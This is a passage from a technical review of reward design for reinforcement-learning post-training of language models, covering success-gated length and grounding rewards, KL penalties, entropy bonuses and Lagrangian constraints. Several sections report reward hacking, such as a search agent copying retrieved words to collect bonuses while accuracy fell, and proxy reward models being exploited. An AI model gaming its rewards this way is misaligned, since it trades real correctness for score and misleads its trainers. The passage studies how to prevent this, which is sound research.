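Switching from the sum to the gate changes only the third row, where a short wrong answer gets no reward instead of the same reward as a long correct one.

The gate also changes which problems deserve a long answer. A short attempt now scores $p_S(1+w)$ on average, so a long one is better if

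$$w < \frac{p_L}{p_S} - 1$$

Suppose a model solves a hard problem 10% of the time with a short answer and 50% with a long one. The critical weight is 0.4 when the length reward is simply added and 4 when it is gated on success. On an easy problem with success rates of 90% and 95%, gating raises the critical weight only from 0.05 to about 0.06. With a weight of 1, a gated length reward is therefore nearly as strong as an ungated one on the easy problem, but on the hard problem the long answer earns more.

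Liu and colleagues tested this gate on the 7-billion-parameter model. The table again gives accuracy, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Benchmark | Sum, GRPO | Gate, GRPO | Sum, GDPO | Gate, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| AMC | 83.8% (0.6%) | 82.9% (8.6%) | 84.0% (0.3%) | 85.9% (3.8%) |
| Olympiad | 60.2% (1.1%) | 59.1% (10.3%) | 59.7% (0.4%) | 60.8% (6.2%) |
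| Minerva | 53.2% (0.2%) | 53.2% (2.5%) | 53.8% (0.1%) | 53.4% (1.0%) |
| MATH | 94.1% (0.5%) | 93.2% (2.7%) | 93.9% (0.1%) | 93.9% (1.4%) |

Correctness no longer dropped much at the start of training. With GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, to slightly above the untrained model's 55.4%, and the extra violations were concentrated on the harder benchmarks, as expected from the arithmetic. With GRPO, the gate allowed many more long answers but raised accuracy only on the AIME and lowered it on three of the other four benchmarks, so gating alone was evidently not enough.

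When short correct answers are rare, GDPO favours them more strongly than GRPO does. Suppose eight of 16 answers are correct and only one of those is short. Under GRPO, the short correct answer has an advantage of 2.36 and each long correct one has 0.72. Under GDPO, which normalises the gated length reward separately, the advantages are 4.87 and 0.74. This would explain why GDPO had fewer violations, but not why it was more accurate.

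With the gate, a designer could also use the reward's weight to choose how much length to allow. As Liu and colleagues lowered the gated reward's weight from 1 to 0.25, violations rose steadily on both AIME and MATH, whereas changing the ungated reward's weight had produced no clear pattern.

Not every auxiliary term needs a gate. In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to programs that passed every test, but gave a separate reward to any program that ran without errors. Adding this ungated reward under GDPO cut the share of faulty programs on one benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the test pass rate went from 65.8% to 65.6%. On another benchmark, the pass rate fell by 3.3 points. A program has to run before it can pass a test, so this reward mostly supports the main objective, whereas the length reward often conflicts with it.

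### A search agent that scored higher and answered worse

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the longest account of gating in practice, for the tool-using agent whose five-term reward appeared earlier. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The main objective was F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The four auxiliary terms were a bonus for grounding (using words from the retrieved passages) and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls.

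Verma first added the five terms together. The table shows the results, where accuracy is the share of held-out questions whose answers exactly matched the reference.

| Step | Training score | Exact match | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | about 26.8% | grounding improving |
| 1,000 | about 0.50 | about 19.9% | 88% grounding, about one search |
| 1,302 | collapse | poor | overlong, truncated answers |
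| 1,416 | collapse again | poor | same, with twice the length limit |

Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but it is visible in the figures by step 1,000. Verma also writes that the agent learned to search a lot, which doesn't fit with one search per question. A simpler reading is that the agent found the easiest way to satisfy the auxiliary terms, which was to search once and then answer in words copied from the results. Such an answer earns the grounding bonus and avoids most of the penalties whether or not it is correct.

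Verma argues that new weights would only have moved the problem, since each term still paid out independently of correctness. That is too strong, because some weights would be small enough to make correctness the better option, but the previous sections show how hard they can be to find. Verma changed the form of the reward instead:

$$R = f_1 + f_1\,\sigma(f_1)\,\times(\text{grounding} - \text{cost} - \text{redundancy} - \text{malformed calls})$$

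Each auxiliary term also has its own weight, omitted here. The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which rises from 0.50 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. The gate is therefore 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Most of this variation comes from the factor of $f_1$, and the sigmoid only makes the gate slightly nonlinear.

Suppose an answer's auxiliary terms add up to 0.6. If the answer is completely wrong, the reward is 0.6 under the sum and 0 under the gate. If it is perfect, the reward is 1.6 under the sum and 1.44 under the gate. Under the sum, the agent can therefore make up for a loss of 0.5 in F1 by improving its search behaviour, but under the gate the same loss also shrinks the reward for good search behaviour.

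According to Verma, the gate stopped the reward hacking. The ablations, in which Verma removed one ingredient at a time, give a more qualified picture:

- With F1 alone, the agent made floods of unnecessary searches and collapsed. Verma stopped the run at about step 600.
- With all five terms but no gate, the agent survived, though it did worse and declined.
- With the gate but without Clip-Cov, a method that limits updates to the tokens doing most to narrow the policy's choices, accuracy zigzagged.
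- With a constant gate, it did worst of these four.

The ungated agent survived this time, although the original ungated agent had collapsed. Something else that changed between the two runs, perhaps Clip-Cov, must have prevented a second collapse. Verma therefore concludes that gating improves the quality of learning but is not needed to prevent collapse. The gap between the constant gate and no gate is odd, because a constant gate only changes the weights in an ordinary weighted sum. The gap must come from those weights, from other details of the runs, or from chance.

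These are one author's experiments on one small model, and the ablation table lists a verdict for each variant but no scores or repeated runs. The tests of individual terms are incomplete. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the run without the search cost at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started.

The accuracy figures are uncertain too. Two later evaluations of the same gated agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the difference. That gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%, so the fall is meaningful only if both numbers came from the same evaluation. Verma also reports that the gated agent scored 61.1% and 33.3% on two benchmarks, but gives the same two figures for a run that tested a better description of the search tool. The case is a believable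 example of an agent giving up correctness for easier rewards, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the gate adds.

### Does the gate have to be smooth?

Verma argues that a hard gate, which jumps from 0 to 1 when the answer counts as correct, makes training unstable, and that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable. Elsewhere in the same book, Verma lists a hard gate as the version that worked for the search agent, and recommends soft gates until a model succeeds some of the time and hard gates after that. These positions are inconsistent, and the argument about differentiability is mistaken.

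Policy-gradient methods never differentiate the reward. In the update formula from the first section, the reward affects only the advantage, which multiplies the gradient of the policy's log probability. Even with a strict pass/fail reward, the expected reward varies smoothly with the policy's parameters, because a small change in the parameters slightly changes how often the policy passes. Like a pass/fail reward, F1 itself isn't smooth. It is calculated from whole words, so it jumps between values as the answer changes.

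The benefit of the smooth gate is that it gives partly correct answers some credit for grounding. If two answers each have an F1 of 0.5, only one is grounded, and grounding is worth 0.4, a hard gate that requires a perfect answer gives both 0.5, so the model learns nothing about grounding from comparing them. The smooth gate gives the grounded answer 0.62 and the other 0.50. A staircase gate with steps at an F1 of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would also separate them, even though it is no more differentiable than the hard gate. Comparing a staircase gate with a smooth one would show whether smoothness adds anything.

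Partial credit also rewards some wrong answers. If the reference answer is "John Quincy Adams" and the agent answers "John Adams", a different president, the F1 is still 0.8 and the gate value is 0.55. The agent receives three quarters of the reward that a perfect answer would earn for the same searching behaviour. A hard gate would give it nothing. Which gate is better depends on whether a high score means the answer is nearly right. This is more often true when the score is the share of tests a program passes than when it measures the overlap between words in a name.

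### What a gate still allows

A gate stops the model from earning auxiliary rewards for wrong answers, but the model may still accept a lower chance of being right in return for a larger reward when it is. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, gave wrong answers 0 and correct answers of $L$ tokens

$$R = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{L}}$$

They trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and varied the bonus $\alpha$. These are averages of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model.

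| Bonus $\alpha$ | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME | Tokens on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 92.6% | 92.4% | 54.7% | 4,141 |
| 1 | 91.6% | 91.2% | 55.0% | 2,015 |
| 4 | 90.1% | 91.3% | 55.7% | 1,906 |
| 8 | 91.9% | 88.5% | 50.7% | 1,362 |
| 10 | 87.6% | 78.9% | 42.3% | 816 |

With a bonus of up to 4, the model halved the length of its answers on MATH500 with little loss of accuracy. With a bonus of 10, its accuracy fell by more than 12 points on both harder benchmarks, even though wrong answers earned no reward.

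The expected reward is the chance of success times the reward for success. At $\alpha = 10$, a correct answer earns a reward of 1.5 if it takes 400 tokens and 2 if it takes 100. Cutting the answer to 100 tokens raises the expected reward as long as the model keeps more than 75% of its original accuracy. At $\alpha = 4$, it would have to keep more than 86%. Training only on easy problems makes the damage worse, because requiring success can't preserve long reasoning on hard problems that aren't in the training data.

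Gating also does nothing when every answer in a group is correct. Only length then varies, so GRPO cancels the length reward's weight, as explained earlier. If half of the answers take 200 tokens and half take 220, a bonus of 4 makes their rewards differ by only 0.013, but their advantages are still +1 and −1. Ling and colleagues found that answers shortened so fast under GRPO that the model neglected accuracy. They switched to RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With RLOO, the advantages in this example are less than 0.01 in size.

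Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, also give a length reward only to correct answers, but they base it on where an answer's length falls between the shortest and longest correct answers to that question, with a guaranteed minimum for any correct answer. This stops questions that need long answers from dominating the comparison. But a 20-token difference on one question can then count as much as a 5,000-token difference on another, which Ling and colleagues chose an absolute bonus to avoid.

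Some bonuses cause problems even when they are given only on success. He and colleagues first gave the video model a bonus for every kind of action it used, whatever the outcome. The model began repeating one simple action in a loop, and its reasoning turned into meaningless text. Giving the bonus only when the final answer was correct stopped this, but the model still took actions that made no sense, such as requesting different frames from the ones its reasoning had just chosen. Those actions still earned the bonus if the answer happened to be right, so the researchers added rules that cancelled the whole reward when the actions and the reasoning didn't match.

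They also tried a bonus that grew with every extra turn the model took, and training collapsed with or without the gate. Even when gated, this bonus has no upper limit, so a correct answer after ten turns always scores higher than one after three, and the model can keep raising its score without answering more questions correctly.

Gating penalties carries additional risks. Under Verma's formula, a completely wrong answer scores 0 however many searches the agent runs, so the agent has no reason to stop searching when it is failing. A perfect answer scores below 0, and so worse than a completely wrong one, if the penalties exceed the grounding bonus by more than about 1.37. For web agents, Verma recommends gating only rewards for efficiency and similar refinements, and applying penalties for loops, unsafe actions and malformed calls whether or not the agent succeeds.

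### When success is rare

If a model almost never succeeds, it almost never receives a reward that is gated on success. Suppose 2% of answers are correct and one correct answer in ten is also short. Only about 3% of groups of 16 then contain an answer that receives the length reward. Most groups contain no correct answer, so with a pass/fail main objective every reward in them is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the two rewards were added instead, the model would learn from these groups to write short wrong answers, so gating is an improvement for a length reward. Gating is a problem if the auxiliary behaviour is something the model needs in order to succeed, such as calling a tool correctly.

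A common solution is to teach the model the basics before the gate applies. He and colleagues trained their video model on 2,392 worked examples so that it knew how to request frames before reinforcement learning began. Verma suggests doing the same, starting with easier tasks, or rewarding progress that software can confirm, such as a form field that now holds the right value. Clicking on the field shouldn't earn a reward, because the agent could click repeatedly without filling it in.

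Even with some correct answers in each group, a gated length penalty can weaken the lesson about correctness. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse a reward of $1-\gamma L$ for a correct answer of $L$ tokens and 0 for a wrong one. If a fraction $\rho$ of the group is correct, with an average length of $\bar L$, a correct answer's advantage before any division by the standard deviation is

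$$A = (1-\rho) - \gamma\,(L - \rho\bar L)$$

The formula compares $L$ with $\rho\bar L$ rather than $\bar L$, the average length of correct answers, because the wrong answers' zeros lower the baseline. Suppose a quarter of the answers are correct, they average 4,000 tokens, and $\gamma$ is 0.0001. A correct answer of average length then has an advantage of $0.75 - 0.30 = 0.45$, instead of the 0.75 it would have if compared with $\bar L$, so the model gets a weaker push towards it.

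All correct answers lose the same 0.30, so their ranking by length doesn't change. But the penalty shrinks the gap between correct and wrong answers from 1 to 0.6. A bonus such as Ling and colleagues' widens the gap, because it raises the reward for every correct answer further above zero.

Peng and colleagues also point out that one penalty can't suit every problem. At the same rate, a correct 500-token answer to an easy problem scores 0.95, so shortening it gains little. Solving a hard problem in 8,000 tokens scores only 0.20, hardly better than giving up.

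Their method scores the length of each correct answer relative to the other correct answers, then multiplies that score by the group's success rate. If the model solves a problem one time in eight, the length term has an eighth of its full strength. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition problems, with these results.

| Training | GSM8K | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
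| None | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| Correctness only | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Linear length penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Their method | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

Their method shortened answers on both benchmarks and matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of training on correctness alone. Without scaling by success rate, AIME accuracy was 21.9%, the same as before training. The 4.6-point difference is little more than one problem on a 30-problem test, but it is in the direction the analysis predicts.

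The evidence for the baseline problem is less clear. Peng and colleagues argue that the diluted baseline penalizes correct answers too harshly, which should make them too short. But when they put the wrong answers back into the length comparison, answers became longer. On MATH500, length rose from 3,248 to 3,973 tokens and accuracy from 86.2% to 86.5%. Comparing only correct answers seems to help shorten them, but perhaps not for the reason given.

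The linear penalty's results don't quite fit the difficulty explanation either. Compared with training on correctness alone, the penalty lowered scores by 9 points on the school-level problems and by under 2 on the AIME, but a penalty too severe for hard problems should have done more harm on the AIME. The effect that Ling and colleagues describe may explain these results better. The linear penalty was used with GRPO, and on training problems that the model always solved, length was the only thing left to learn.

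## What do KL penalties and entropy bonuses do to the balance between rewards?

A KL penalty pulls a model towards its earlier behaviour, which limits how strongly the model responds to all of its rewards. When the penalty is weak, an auxiliary term worth a tenth of a point can determine almost every choice between responses that score equally on the main objective. An entropy bonus has a similar effect, but it pulls the model towards randomness.

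### Why developers add these terms

Training on human feedback usually relies on a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people would prefer. It is reliable only for responses like those it learned from, and reinforcement learning tends to find unusual responses that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) credits Stiennon and colleagues with first applying this penalty to each token.

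Entropy bonuses are meant to counter a loss of variety in the model's responses, which researchers call entropy collapse. Training makes successful tokens more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives. Once all the responses in a group look alike, they earn the same reward and give GRPO no training signal. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages.

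The two terms are closely related, as an identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes clear:

$$-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

A KL penalty is an entropy bonus, $H(\pi)$, plus a reward for responses that are likely under the reference model. If the reference model gives every response the same probability, that reward is constant and only the entropy bonus remains.

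### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of response $y$. Training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) enforces this with an extra variable $\lambda$. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

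$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since $\lambda$ and the 1 are the same for every response, they affect only the overall scale. Solving for $\pi(y)$ and substituting the composite reward gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{main}}(y) + w\,R_{\text{aux}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If responses A and B are equally likely under the reference and equally good on the main objective, but A earns 0.1 more from the weighted auxiliary term, the odds of A over B are $e^{0.1/\beta}$. The last column gives the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one when correctness is worth 1 point and nothing else differs.

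| $\beta$ | Odds of A over B | A's share of the two | Odds of correct over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% | 7.4 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88% | 490 million |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.995% | about $10^{43}$ |

At 0.05, the auxiliary term breaks most ties but cannot make a wrong answer competitive with a correct one. Ties are common under a pass/fail reward, because all correct answers receive the same reward regardless of their length, tone or method, as do all wrong ones. A small auxiliary term can therefore determine almost everything that the main objective leaves open.

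When two responses earn the same main reward, the auxiliary weight $w$ and the KL coefficient $\beta$ affect their relative probability only through the ratio $w/\beta$. Halving $\beta$ then has the same effect as doubling $w$, so a developer who weakens the KL penalty to speed up learning on the main task also strengthens every auxiliary term.

The reference model still matters when it makes one response much more likely than another. If response A starts out 1,000 times less likely than response B, A's reward must be higher by $\beta\ln 1000$, or $6.9\beta$, for the two to become equally likely. That difference is 0.35 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 0.07 at $\beta = 0.01$, so a bonus of 0.1 for A makes it the more likely response only at the lower value.

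The penalty also makes the switch between behaviours at a critical weight more gradual. Suppose one behaviour earns 0.2 more on the main objective, another earns 1 more on the auxiliary term, and the two are equally likely under the reference. The critical weight is 0.2. At $\beta = 0.05$, the second behaviour's share rises gradually from 10% at a weight of 0.09 to 90% at 0.31. At $\beta = 0.001$, the same change happens between 0.198 and 0.202, so the switch is almost as abrupt as with no penalty.

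These calculations assume that training uses the raw rewards. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can tilt the policy even further toward the bonus when answers tie on the main reward. If every answer in a group is correct and half earn a bonus of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.05. Dividing by it has the same effect on that prompt as dividing $\beta$ by 20.

### Does a KL penalty preserve variety?

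Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives some probability to every response that the reference can produce, but that probability can be too small to matter. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the nonzero probabilities that the penalty prevents collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula, and the mathematics in both papers is correct. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that at a coefficient of 0.001, small differences in reward leave effectively one solution.

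If two correct answers have equal rewards, the KL penalty keeps their odds relative to each other the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of its coefficient $\beta$. Lowering the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare correct method more likely relative to a common one.

Their solution uses the tie-breaking effect. They raise the reward of each good but rare response just enough to cancel the reference model's preference for a common one. In the example above, a response 1,000 times rarer would get an extra $6.9\beta$. This change made outputs more varied without lowering their quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. An accidental auxiliary term of the same size would have an equally strong effect.

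### When the KL coefficient is too small or too large

Dai and colleagues studied how a policy can exploit reward models, using a large "gold" model in place of human judges and training smaller "proxy" models to imitate it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against each proxy. With most standard methods, the proxy's score kept rising after the gold score stopped rising with it, which researchers call over-optimisation.

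The proxies failed mainly on unfamiliar text. When responses contained only tokens that were plausible given the proxy's training data, the proxy ranked pairs of responses the same way as the gold model 75.9% of the time. For other responses, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance, and these responses became more common as training went on.

Dai and colleagues tried several KL coefficients and found that the penalty kept the gold score rising only while the model stayed close to its starting point. Their method, which penalises implausible tokens directly, avoided over-optimisation even when the model moved further away. A KL penalty measures how far the model has moved but not whether the reward is still accurate there. A coefficient large enough to stop the model from exploiting the reward can therefore also block useful changes.

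The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows how too strong a KL penalty can hold back training. The developers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a KL coefficient of 0.001, then continued from the same point with either 0.001 or 0. With the penalty, the model's divergence from the reference fell rapidly towards zero and its score on the 2024 AIME stopped improving significantly. The developers removed the penalty from all their released models.

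A KL coefficient of 0.001 could hold a model back, even though rewards have overwhelming influence at 0.01 in the table above. The likely reason is that real training moves much further from the reference model than the theoretical optimum does. The smallest KL divergence that makes a model always right comes from keeping the reference model's correct answers in their original proportions and dropping the rest. If 2% of the reference model's answers are correct, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.02) = 3.9$ and the penalty is only 0.004. Real training changes token choices throughout the response. An average divergence of 0.1 per token over 8,000 tokens adds up to 800, which gives a penalty of 0.8, almost as large as the reward for a correct answer.

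*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small $\beta$ moves training towards repetition. A real network can't represent that ideal mixture of correct answers exactly, but it can easily learn to repeat one of them, and when $\beta$ is small, any gain in correctness outweighs the loss of variety.

Verma's coding experiments are harder to interpret. Without a KL penalty, the model's entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. The next run did not collapse, but Verma had added both a KL penalty and Clip-Cov, the update-limiting method from the search-agent runs. A later run with a KL coefficient of 0.01 stayed stable for 146 steps, but the model did not learn. Verma attributes the lack of learning to tasks that were too hard for the model, but several other settings had changed.

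### Why entropy bonuses can produce nonsense

A very strong KL penalty returns the model to its original, coherent behaviour, whereas a very strong entropy bonus pushes it towards choosing tokens at random.

The formula also shows why long responses make this worse. With an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha$ and no KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to $e^{R/\alpha}$, so all strings of tokens have equal weight before reward is taken into account. Suppose the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and exactly one 10-token answer is correct. There are about $e^{119}$ possible answers, so the correct one gets half of the probability only when $\alpha$ is about $1/119$, or 0.008. For a 1,000-token answer, $\alpha$ has to be about 0.00008. Real tasks have many correct answers, and training starts from a capable model, so the actual limits are different. But *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace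 Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that a bonus that is harmless for short responses can become harmful for reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

In the Skywork experiments, even small entropy bonuses eventually caused this failure. The developers continued training a mathematics model with fixed coefficients of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. In each case entropy eventually shot up and the model collapsed, sooner with larger coefficients. In an earlier experiment with a different setup, though, a coefficient of 0.005 had prevented entropy collapse better than 0.001 and produced higher test scores.

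Without an entropy bonus, the entropy of Verma's search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, its responses became alike, and learning stalled. A large bonus made its output incoherent. Verma gives conflicting accounts of a smaller bonus. The main text describes entropy collapsing again, while an appendix describes it exploding more slowly than with the large bonus, after a temporary peak in accuracy. Verma gives no coefficients for these runs, but concludes that no fixed bonus can work, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training.

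Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, found that a fixed entropy bonus could help, depending on the difficulty of the task. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on either easy school-level problems or hard competition problems. Larger bonuses raised accuracy on the hard problems and lowered it on the easy ones. At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both and responses became much longer.

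High entropy doesn't guarantee useful variety either. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes runs in which a remedy for entropy collapse later led to excessive entropy. The models used varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps" early in training, but between steps 80 and 200 their reasoning settled into rigid patterns built on words such as "so" and "let". Entropy also stayed up in Verma's search-agent run without Clip-Cov, but accuracy zigzagged. In a separate comparison on a larger model, Verma found that the method with lower entropy was about four times as accurate. Low entropy can mean either that a model has stopped exploring or that it has learned what works.

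### Steering the coefficient towards a target

A developer can set a target for the divergence or entropy and let software adjust the coefficient to reach it, rather than fixing the coefficient. OpenAI did this for the KL penalty in 2019 experiments with human feedback. The software raised the coefficient by a small percentage when the divergence was above its target and lowered it when the divergence was below.

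Soft actor-critic, an algorithm widely used for robot control, adopted the same idea for entropy around the same time. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the algorithm's entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. In the automatic version, the designer sets a target entropy and the software strengthens the bonus whenever the policy becomes too predictable, so the coefficient works like a multiplier on a constraint.

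Zhang and colleagues use a similar controller for language models. At each step, it updates the bonus's strength $\alpha$ according to the current entropy $H_t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \max\!\big(0,\;\alpha_t + \eta\,\text{sign}(H^* - H_t)\big)$$

The step size is $\eta$. The target $H^*$ is 40% of the model's initial entropy, because starting entropy varies widely between models and datasets. The full method also applies the bonus only to prompts where fewer than 20% of responses are correct, and gives the hardest prompts the largest bonus. The table gives accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter model. Clip-Cov uses no entropy bonus.

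| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20.5% | 18.5% | 62.8% | 82.0% | 46.0% |
| Fixed bonus | 23.4% | 21.9% | 63.9% | 86.1% | 48.8% |
| Entropy target only | 29.4% | 21.4% | 73.8% | 89.4% | 53.5% |
| Difficulty rule only | 28.9% | 23.5% | 73.6% | 88.9% | 53.7% |
| Both | 31.4% | 25.1% | 75.6% | 89.4% | 55.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 30.8% | 24.4% | 74.5% | 90.4% | 55.0% |

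Adjusting the bonus worked clearly better than keeping it fixed, but replacing it with Clip-Cov worked almost as well as the full method. Zhang and colleagues got a slightly higher average, 55.8%, by applying the bonus only to prompts where every response failed. GRPO's advantages are all zero on those prompts, so the correctness reward contributes no gradient for the bonus to counteract.

The Skywork controller has a fixed entropy target of 0.2 and changes the bonus's coefficient by 0.005 per step. After ten steps below the target, the coefficient can reach 0.05, five times the largest fixed value that had caused collapse. The bonus is safer here than with a fixed coefficient because the controller switches it off completely whenever entropy is above the target.

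When a KL controller adjusts $\beta$, it also changes the influence of an auxiliary term in a composite reward, even if the term's weight stays the same. If the controller halves $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.025, an auxiliary difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two otherwise tied responses by 55 instead of 7.4.

### What recent recipes do

Published recipes differ on the KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1 used a coefficient of 0.001, and the Skywork models used no penalty. Verma recommends a coefficient of at least 0.001 to stop the model drifting. Verma also subtracts the penalty from the reward, because the usual method of putting it in the training objective gives a biased gradient. But a penalty inside the reward goes through group normalisation like any other auxiliary term, so its coefficient cancels whenever no other reward term varies within a group.

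The case for removing the KL penalty is strongest when software can check the answers, because there is no reward model to exploit. The Skywork developers tested its removal with a reward for correctness alone. If a reward for style or length were added without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective would limit how strongly the model came to favor the style or length it rewards among equally correct answers.

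Zhang and colleagues note that many recent recipes also leave out the entropy bonus. Some instead change the clipping rule, which limits how much an update can alter a token's probability. Raising only the upper limit lets the probability of rare but successful tokens rise faster. In Verma's search agent, this delayed entropy collapse but did not prevent it. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) keeps the bonus but calculates entropy over a reduced set of tokens, so the bonus doesn't reward spreading probability across the whole vocabulary.

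Whether training needs a KL penalty or an entropy bonus also depends on how many updates it makes on each batch of responses. A Skywork test model trained with neither term and one update per batch reached 69.2% on the 2024 AIME after 2,700 steps, close to the final released model's score. With two or four updates per batch, entropy fell to very low values within a few steps, and test performance stopped improving consistently.

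## Can a constraint with an adaptive multiplier replace the weight?

A designer who can't find a good weight can instead set a limit on the auxiliary term and let software adjust the weight until the policy meets the limit. In simulated control, this often works better than a fixed weight. But the designer still has to choose the limit, and a bad one can let the term dominate or be neglected, just as a bad weight can.

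### From a weight to a limit

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected main return, $C(\pi)$ its expected total cost, and $d$ the limit. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi) \le d$$

Researchers call a task with limits of this kind a constrained Markov decision process. The usual way to solve it starts from the Lagrangian, which subtracts a penalty for exceeding the limit:

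$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is never negative. At any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that maximises $J - \lambda C$. That is an ordinary composite reward with $\lambda$ as the weight. The new part is a rule for changing the weight after each round of training:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\!\big(0,\;\lambda_k + \eta\,(C(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

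The multiplier rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under, at a speed set by the step size $\eta$. Methods that alternate between improving the policy and updating the multiplier are called primal-dual methods. Controllers that steer entropy towards a target work in much the same way.

### Four updates by hand

The robot with four policies illustrates this rule. Its task returns and energy use were idle (0, 0), walk (60, 20), jog (70, 50) and sprint (100, 80). Suppose the energy limit is 50, the multiplier starts at 0, the step size is 0.02, and training always finds the best policy for the current multiplier.

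| Update | Multiplier | Best policy | Return | Cost | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | sprint | 100 | 80 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | sprint | 100 | 80 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | walk | 60 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | sprint | 100 | 80 | 1.2 |

From then on the robot alternates between walking and sprinting. Over time it averages a return of 80 at a cost of exactly 50. No mixture of the four policies can average a higher return within the limit. Jog, the best single policy that meets the limit, returns only 70.

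A smaller step size wouldn't stop the switching. The robot sprints when the weight is below 2/3, putting the cost 30 over the limit, and walks when it is above 2/3, putting the cost 30 under. At exactly 2/3, sprinting, walking and every mixture of the two earn the same reward, so the robot has no reason to choose the half-and-half mixture over sprinting every time, even though only the mixture meets the limit.

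Still, 2/3 is the right multiplier for finding the best achievable return. At any multiplier, the highest value of the Lagrangian is an upper bound on the return of every policy that meets the limit. That bound is 100 at a multiplier of 0, 82 at 0.6 and 96 at 1.2. It is lowest at 2/3, where it equals the mixture's return of 80. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain that the lowest bound always equals the best achievable return in constrained problems of this kind. Finding the best multiplier therefore gives that return, but not necessarily a policy that achieves it.

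The limit also applies only to the average. Half of the robot's episodes use 80 units of energy, which would be unacceptable if anything over 50 burned out a motor. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, warn that a limit on expected cost can leave roughly a 50% chance of exceeding it. They constrain the probability of staying safe instead.

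### When no multiplier gives the right policy

The task with two regions and a hub, where no fixed weights worked, is a harder case. Adaptive multipliers run into the same problem there because the Lagrangian is itself a weighted sum. The best multiplier for each region is 1, and at those values every policy has the same Lagrangian value. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common, because constrained problems often need a policy that randomises, while a weighted sum always has a best policy that doesn't. Both can be true only if several policies tie at the best multipliers.

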